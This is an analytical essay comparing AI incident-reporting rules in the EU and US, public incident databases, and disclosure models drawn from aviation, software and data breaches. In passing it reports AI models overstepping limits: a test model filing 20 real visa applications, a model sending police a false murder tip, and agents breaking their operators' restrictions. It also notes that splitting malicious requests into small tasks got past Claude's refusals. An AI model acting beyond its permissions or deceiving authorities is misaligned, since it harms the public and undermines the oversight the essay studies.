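European law defines a serious incident more broadly. Under the AI Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to someone's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death is enough, whether or not the model acted on its own. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it also covers American companies that do so.

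However, Article 73 requires reports only from providers of high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive fields such as employment, education and migration, or for products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Providers must report widespread infringements or harm to critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten, and other serious outcomes within fifteen, according to AI CERTs, a training company. The reports go to national authorities, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains.

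The European Commission published its draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, when it expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amending regulation enters into force, less than a week before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

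Neither date is specific to Article 73. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it seems no one could owe a report before the rules on those systems apply. Even then, the article mostly won't cover general chatbots. The Act classes AI intended to influence elections as high-risk, but a company that sells a general assistant doesn't intend that use. A propaganda office that built its own election tool might count as the provider, but it would be unlikely to report itself.

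Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the EU did not postpone along with the high-risk rules. Since August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

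This code comes closest to covering ordinary misuse. It counts harm to mental as well as physical health, so a company could well have to report sexualised images that seriously harmed the person they depict. xAI signed the safety chapter, so the Grok images would be a plausible case. But the harm must be "serious", and the company makes the first decision about whether a particular woman's distress, or a breach of her rights, was grave enough. Fraud is harder to fit in, unless losing the money seriously harms a victim's health or counts as serious harm to property.

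Under the code, companies have to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations. But they have to report an influence operation as an incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

The July 2026 amendments also include a targeted ban on AI systems for making nonconsensual intimate images and child abuse material. The ban doesn't create a public record of the people who use these systems.

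### Washington

President Trump and leaders from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. None of the four requires a company to report an incident to the government or the public.

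The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor may well find misuse while checking how a company monitors its models, and the audit findings will go to the board.

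The government asked for incident reports ten days after the signing. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. The White House task force responded with a statement telling all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. The task force didn't define an incident or name a penalty, but it told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the public as well as the agencies involved.

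Read literally, the order covers every scam email written with ChatGPT, and no company could report all of those. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the order as being about "rogue behavior" by the companies' products, which is the more likely meaning given what prompted it.

The order also has an uncertain legal basis. Three weeks earlier, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) had found no broad federal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October. They put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches,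 hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

Jailbreaks are the item on that list closest to ordinary misuse, because they are users' attempts to get a model past its safeguards. If Michael's system includes them, the government will hear about some misuse that companies now keep to themselves. But much misuse needs no jailbreak. A request for a friendly message from a dating agency or a short article on electricity prices looks harmless, so the model will usually write it.

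The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that deliberately excludes misuse. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An event doesn't qualify if an adversary directed the actions, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The visa applications seem to fit the definition. Generating propaganda at a user's request does not, because the user instructed the model to do it.

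The guidance does include near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. It also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and analyse the root cause. This information would settle most of the questions about cause and date that make usage policies hard to read as a record of misuse, but nobody has asked companies to produce it for cases of fraud or influence operations.

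Older American laws fill only a few of the gaps. Merken and Scarcella note that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. That rule could soon apply to Anthropic, which filed for a public offering in October 2026. All fifty states also require companies to tell people when certain personal data leaks. Both rules cover attacks on a company's systems or data, not customers' forbidden uses of a working product. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would require developers to report models' dangerous capabilities, so it too is mostly about the model rather than customers' misuse.

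Child sexual abuse material is the main exception, because companies must report it to NCMEC no matter who the offender is. The individual reports are confidential, and the public sees only the number of reports.

Slow detection is a problem for all of these deadlines. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so the two months before anyone noticed wouldn't have counted even if this event had qualified. A company that monitors its users less closely will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

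### Public incident databases

The public can read two large collections of AI incidents, and both accept ordinary misuse. One is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that defines an incident broadly as an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part, whether to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a link, usually to a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database.

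This database counts both incidents and reports, so its size is easy to misread. A report is a single article, and a famous failure can have dozens. The database already contained more than 1,000 reports when Sean McGregor introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) examined about 750 incidents. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, a record and 56 percent more than in 2023.

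Anthropic alone banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of that year. Bans and incidents aren't the same thing, but the gap between the two counts is so large that the database can contain only a tiny part of the misuse companies see.

The entries are also a biased sample. A journalist has to hear about a case, think it worth a story and publish it where a volunteer will notice. A celebrity deepfake is more likely to meet all three conditions than a romance scam against men in Indonesia. The yearly rise may therefore reflect more misuse, more journalists covering AI, or more volunteers.

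Whether two entries are duplicates depends partly on how editors define an incident. Paeth and colleagues found that some patterns of incidents are structurally ambiguous, and that editors can't avoid uncertainty about causes, extent of harm and technical details. The Grok scandal could reasonably be counted as one incident, because one product feature caused it, or as thousands, because each woman suffered a separate harm. Editors can attach similar events to an existing entry as variants, which keeps the list manageable but makes the total a poor measure of how often such events happen.

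The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other collection, its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software searches the world's news, picks out stories about harm from AI and groups those that seem to describe the same event. It covers far more articles than volunteers could read, but it can record one event as two when newspapers describe it differently. The OECD acknowledges that the press probably reports only some of the incidents that occur.

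In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, a standard form that contains no cases. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as the harm and the AI system involved. If several countries used the form, researchers could more easily recognise the same incident in two national lists. The European Commission says it wants its own reporting rules to align with the framework and the monitor. But a government could adopt every field and still keep the answers confidential.

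Both databases depend heavily on companies for cases of covert misuse. Outsiders can find a fake news site, but they often can't tell which chatbot wrote it. The company that runs the chatbot can, and if it describes the operation in a threat report, journalists may cover it and the databases may add it. The entry still relies on the company's account.

### One propaganda network under every regime

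Suppose that in February 2027 a large American AI company discovers that a foreign propaganda office has used its chatbot to build forty fake local news sites with readers in the United States and Europe. The operators paid for ordinary accounts, requested each article themselves and never had to trick the model. Nobody has been hurt, as far as anyone knows. The company bans the accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes real operations much like this one.

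| Regime | Must the company report it? | Would there be a public record? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, there is no catastrophic harm and the model hasn't deceived its developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost certainly not, for the same reasons | No |
| Article 73 | No, the high-risk rules don't apply yet and a general chatbot would mostly fall outside them | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably not, unless the campaign breached fundamental-rights law | No |
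| White House Accord | No | No |
| Task force order | Unclear, because "incident" has no definition | None promised |
| Federal guidance on control incidents | No, the operators instructed the model | No |
| AI Incident Database | No, it is voluntary | Yes, if someone publishes the case and submits it |
| OECD monitor | No, it is voluntary | Yes, if the press covers the case and the software recognises it |

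If one of the fake articles set off a riot in which sixty people died, the company wouldn't have to report it in California, even though the death toll is above the state's threshold of 50. The model wrote an article at a person's request, which isn't help with a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. Under the EU code, the company would probably have to report the deaths within ten days of learning that its model was involved, because the code also covers harm that a model causes indirectly. The company would send the report to the AI Office and would not have to publish it.

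If the operators had instead asked an AI agent for one website and it had broken through its operator's restrictions to build the other thirty-nine on its own, this would look like a control incident, and the federal guidance would encourage the company to share it with the three agencies. If the operators had needed a jailbreak, Michael's system, once it exists, might cover the case. In every version, readers of the forty sites would see the same articles, and would learn who wrote them only if the company, a journalist or an outside researcher decided to publish that information.

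## Should public incident disclosure replace the reading of policy histories?

A dated report of what someone did with a chatbot is better evidence of misuse than a rule, which a company may have written for other reasons. If companies published such reports consistently, researchers would rarely need to infer misuse from policy changes. But publication has drawbacks, and companies choose which cases to publish, so old policies may still help researchers check the published reports.

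### The case for replacement

A case report can show the scale and method of misuse, which a rule does not. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh who used Claude to write fake news in support of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The person rotated through 29 accounts and wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, 3 long stories and 15 image prompts at a time. It produced at least 1,500 headlines. Anthropic's policy forbids disinformation, but a reader could not have inferred these details from it.

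Case reports can also show whether a company's safeguards worked, while a policy contains only the rule that was broken. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but did worse when the developer split the work into smaller tasks.

Publicity may also make companies safer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings, cites two precedents. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in their financial filings, and AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public. The effect on misuse would probably be weaker, because OpenAI has far less control over a scammer in Cambodia than a mine operator has over its mine. But OpenAI controls how hard it looks for scammers and how quickly it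 bans them.

Anthropic writes that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". Neither Anthropic nor *Whose Risks Count?* suggests that researchers should stop reading policies, but their views lead easily to the argument that disclosure should replace that reading. Companies already hold dated records of what their users did, so making outsiders guess at it from legal wording is wasteful.

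The main difficulty is that companies can disclose a great deal without reporting any events. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. A company can name a risk before anything has gone wrong, so the increase doesn't mean that six times as many companies had incidents. These filings mix anticipated and observed harm, just as usage policies do. Disclosure can replace policy histories only if companies report specific, dated events.

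### The case for confidential reports

Attackers read public security reports too. Anthropic investigated a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. The attacker apparently prepared attacks on particular targets by collecting bug-bounty submissions, which are reports of security flaws that researchers send to companies for a reward. The attacker also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. Someone like this would certainly study a detailed account of how to get past Claude's safeguards.

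The danger of a report depends on the details it includes. Anthropic reported that splitting up a task sometimes works, but several of the groups it caught were already doing that. The exact prompts would help attackers more, and the public can learn that the misuse happened without seeing them.

Reports can also expose users who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, but withholds the names of the institutions and countries. Withholding them seems right, since the people involved are working scientists and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, but it also makes the cases almost impossible for outsiders to check. When Anthropic did name a surveillance company, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, readers could compare its account with a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists. That investigation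 had found a brochure for a similar S2T product in leaked Colombian military files.

Publication may also penalise the companies that look hardest for misuse. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no other private company had published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Someone comparing public records would find five such cases at Anthropic and might conclude that Claude was the most dangerous chatbot. Requiring every large developer to report would make the comparison fairer, but a company that barely monitored its users could still report nothing. Each company would therefore also have to disclose how much activity it examined and how.

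A company that fears embarrassment might report less misuse, or look for it less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can cause under-reporting. It proposes replacing narrative in standard reports with categories broad enough that each contains many cases. That would protect users and trade secrets, but it would reduce the Bangladeshi operation to something like "disinformation, South Asia". Researchers could count such cases but would learn little about how they worked.

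Full confidentiality would remove the public pressure that makes disclosure useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much to publish when outside evaluators work inside an AI company. If they publish nothing, developers may be more willing to let them in, but nobody outside can judge the review or press the developer to fix serious problems. One compromise lets the developer block publication of the findings but not of the review's purpose and dates. A similar rule for misuse would let a company withhold the details of a case but require it to disclose the type of misuse and when it happened. Those two facts alone would answer the questions that readers now try to answer from policy changes.

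*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests a similar compromise for models that companies use internally. Developers would publish short summaries and give confidential details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Applied to misuse, this approach answers the objections about attackers and users' privacy fairly well. It doesn't fully answer the objection about penalising vigilant companies, because even a short summary can make headlines.

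### The case for keeping the archives

Companies may leave cases out of their disclosures, or not know how far back a problem goes. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that depart from their instructions, describes a record of agents' activity that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, built from public traces the developer didn't control. This record moved the earliest known activity from May 2026 back to March, before any incident the developer had disclosed, and possibly to November 2025.

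Transluce studied what agents did, but customers' misuse is harder for outsiders to trace. An agent that acts on a public website may leave evidence there, but a scam email usually contains no sign of which model wrote it. Outsiders would therefore struggle to build an equally good record of fraud.

Archived policies can partly fill this gap. The company writes them, so they aren't fully independent, but it has to publish the rules that bind its users, and it can't withdraw copies that others have saved. Archived policies also record decisions that wouldn't be in even a perfect database of misuse, such as OpenAI's deletion of its ban on "military and warfare" to suit a customer.

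An archive of old policies can't show whether a company's list of incidents is complete. If OpenAI stops a scam under an existing rule and tells no one, its policy stays the same. Old versions are a good check on what a company claims about its rules, such as Anthropic's statement that it had already banned deceptive campaigns. To check the list of incidents, someone needs access to the company's records or has to collect evidence elsewhere, as Transluce did. *Deviant Machines* argues that an adequate reporting system would count the cases a developer contained as well as the failures. For misuse, this could mean counting the requests a model refused along with those it fulfilled.

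### Aviation: confidential sources, public reports

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots and others share such warnings without naming themselves publicly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites it as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs the system for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

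The aviation example supports protecting the people who report, but not keeping their reports secret. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Investigators also publish detailed findings on major accidents, so confidential reporting adds to the public record rather than replacing it. But NASA warns that its reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to submit them. Voluntary reports of AI misuse would have the same weakness.

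Regulators could be more lenient with AI companies that promptly and honestly report their own slow detection or weak safeguards. European aviation law requires people to report incidents but treats them non-punitively and removes names from the reports, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for reports under the EU AI Act. The leniency shouldn't extend to a user who committed fraud, because AI companies would mostly be reporting someone else's deliberate acts, unlike pilots, who usually report honest mistakes.

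The anonymity of aviation incident reports would be harder for AI companies to copy. There are so many pilots that removing a name and a flight number usually hides who reported. Only a few companies run chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, so readers could often guess which one had caught a large propaganda network.

AI companies already share some warnings privately. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about related activity on OpenAI's service. Such tips can stop misuse without a public report, but the public knows about this one only because Anthropic later published the case.

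### Software: public lists of flaws

Since 1999, software companies and security researchers have listed publicly known flaws in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in which each flaw has its own number. They added about 40,000 in 2024. Researchers usually tell the software's maker first and give it time, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before they publish the details.

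Attackers use public lists of software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, an Iranian group had Claude catalogue known CVE entries for ships' satellite terminals and industrial controls. Other attackers rush to exploit a flaw just after the software's maker releases a fix, before everyone has installed it. But defenders need the same lists to find out which of their systems are at risk. Anthropic's cases show that publishing vulnerabilities can help attackers, but they don't establish that secrecy would be safer overall.

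Waiting for a fix before publishing would suit jailbreaks, since a company can often block a particular trick first. It makes less sense for ordinary fraud, because no software update can stop people from asking for a friendly message and then using it in a romance scam. A company might still delay publication while the police investigate.

The numbering would be useful for all kinds of misuse. Anthropic labels one Russian espionage group GTG-20006, and public reporting links the same group to the name Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft calls one of the group's methods CaptiveCrunch. A researcher who collected reports from several companies could easily count one operation three times. A shared number for each operation would prevent this.

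### Data breaches: a small measured benefit

American breach-notification laws are the best test of whether disclosure reduces harm, because states adopted them at different times. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

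The researchers used a regression with state and time fixed effects, according to an abstract of an earlier draft in beSpacific's *Working Paper*. The regression compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't, while allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. This method can't rule out that a state did something else about identity theft when it passed the law.

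The benefit was small and hard to detect. Breaches caused up to 35 percent of known identity thefts, so a 6.1 percent reduction in thefts caused by breaches is at most about 2 percent of all known thefts. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes an earlier draft in which the researchers found no statistically significant effect. The true effect could be larger than the estimate, because the FTC's data are counts of complaints, and a breach letter may prompt people to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

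Breach notification laws also vary a good deal in whom a company must tell, who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research that separates the laws by these differences, using FTC reports since 2000 and comparing each state with a weighted mix of other states. Lawmakers who want misuse disclosure to reduce harm would have to make the same choices, and an average across all breach laws wouldn't show which version works.

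Breach notification differs from a public database of AI incidents mainly in who receives the notice. Breach laws require notice to the people whose data leaked, who can then freeze their credit or change a password. A public incident database may never reach the victims of a scam. The AI company could sometimes identify the people targeted by misuse. For example, one Chinese user had Claude name ten private citizens for the authorities to "control", and an Iranian unit picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. The breach study is therefore better evidence for warning such people directly than for publishing a list of incidents. A warning could put someone in danger if their government reads their messages, so the company would have to send it carefully.

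### A minimal public record

A useful public record could be short. Eight fields would cover most of what policy histories can't show:

- **First seen:** the earliest activity the company can find in its logs
- **Detected:** when its staff or software noticed
- **Acted on:** when it banned the account or took other action
- **Rule broken:** the clause and the version of the policy
- **Product:** the app, API or coding tool involved
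- **Kind of actor:** such as a criminal group, a government or a contractor
- **Harm:** what happened to people outside the service, as far as the company knows
- **Safeguard or rule changed:** what the company did to prevent a repeat

The first two dates can be months apart, as they were for the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The S2T case shows how much of this record a company already publishes. The table contains the details from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

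| Field | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| First seen | No date |
| Detected | No date |
| Acted on | June 2026, when it banned the account |
| Rule broken | Bans on surveillance and on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, without the policy version |
| Product | Claude, without saying which product |
| Kind of actor | A commercial surveillance company, or someone working for it |
| Harm | The system sorted social media users by location and politics; Anthropic found no evidence that S2T went on to infiltrate groups or hack devices |
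| Safeguard or rule changed | Unspecified "mitigations"; no rule linked to this case |

Anthropic wrote over a page about this case, including the size of the batches of posts (about 25) and the six demographic groups the system used, but a reader can't tell how long the surveillance had lasted. In the same report, Anthropic describes Russian freelancers who used Claude Code to build software for a swarm of attack drones. It says the operation started in mid-May 2026 but doesn't give the date of the ban. A standard form would include the start date and the ban date for each case.

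That start date is more precise than anything in the policy. Anthropic published its new ban on software for weapons targeting and engagement on 8 October 2026, nearly five months after the drone work began. Anthropic doesn't link the rule to this particular case, but the last field of the record would show whether the two are related.

Filling in the blanks would reveal little to attackers, especially if companies gave only the month. A detection date might show a group how long it had gone unnoticed, but the group already knows when it started and when it lost its accounts. Naming S2T was riskier than dating its activity would have been, because a mistake could have harmed an innocent company. The record therefore requires only the kind of actor, not its name.

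A company that bans millions of accounts couldn't fill in eight fields for each account. It could write a record for each operation its staff investigated and publish totals by rule for the other bans. The company would still decide what to investigate, so an auditor should compare the published records with the company's internal list.

### A changelog that gives reasons

An easier reform would be for companies to give a reason for each change to their usage policies. They could choose from a fixed list: misuse on their own service, misuse elsewhere, anticipated misuse, a new law, a new product, a customer's needs, or clearer wording. The people who draft the rules presumably know the reason already, so recording it would take perhaps a line per change.

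OpenAI's entry for 10 January 2024 shows what readers would gain from incident disclosure. OpenAI says there only that it updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The table lists three of the changes, with any reasons OpenAI later gave reporters.

| Change | Reason | Misuse cited |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted "military and warfare" from the examples of forbidden activity | A customer's needs: it was unclear whether the old rule allowed cybersecurity work with DARPA | None |
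| Replaced detailed rules with a few universal principles | Clearer wording and a new product: everyday users could now build GPTs | None |
| Banned GPTs for "fostering romantic companionship" | Not stated | Not stated |

Readers would have learned of the deletion from the first row on the day it happened, before The Intercept found it. By 14 January, Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) quoted a fuller statement from OpenAI, which said it was "already working with DARPA" on tools to secure open-source software. That work began before OpenAI removed the rule that might have prohibited it, so anyone who used the policy change to date OpenAI's first work with the Pentagon would have placed it too late.

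The third row would be the most useful for studying misuse, because OpenAI could have used one word to say whether it had already seen romantic GPTs when it banned them.

A company could give "clearer wording" as its reason for every change, and OpenAI's actual entry comes close to that. But anyone who compares the two archived versions can see that deleting a ban is more than a change of wording. Comparing versions wouldn't reveal that a company had written a rule after a real case if it gave "anticipated misuse" as the reason. Still, a false answer to a specific question is riskier for a company than a vague announcement, because a leak or a lawsuit could show that the answer was false.

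Lawyers may object that admitting the reason for a rule would give evidence to people suing the company. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety measure adopted after the harm to prove negligence, but that protection might not extend to the company's explanation of the measure. Lawmakers could extend it. Even if they don't, a company could say that it had observed misuse without identifying the case.

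Anthropic already does part of this when it links changes to observed misuse, though not rule by rule. OpenAI's summary of the November 2026 changes gives only a general reason that covers both loosening and tightening, so it doesn't explain any particular change.

Reasons in a changelog would mainly keep readers from inferring misuse where there was none. They wouldn't reveal misuse that didn't lead to a rule change, such as the ten operations that OpenAI stopped between its last two revisions. The public would still need incident records to learn about such cases.
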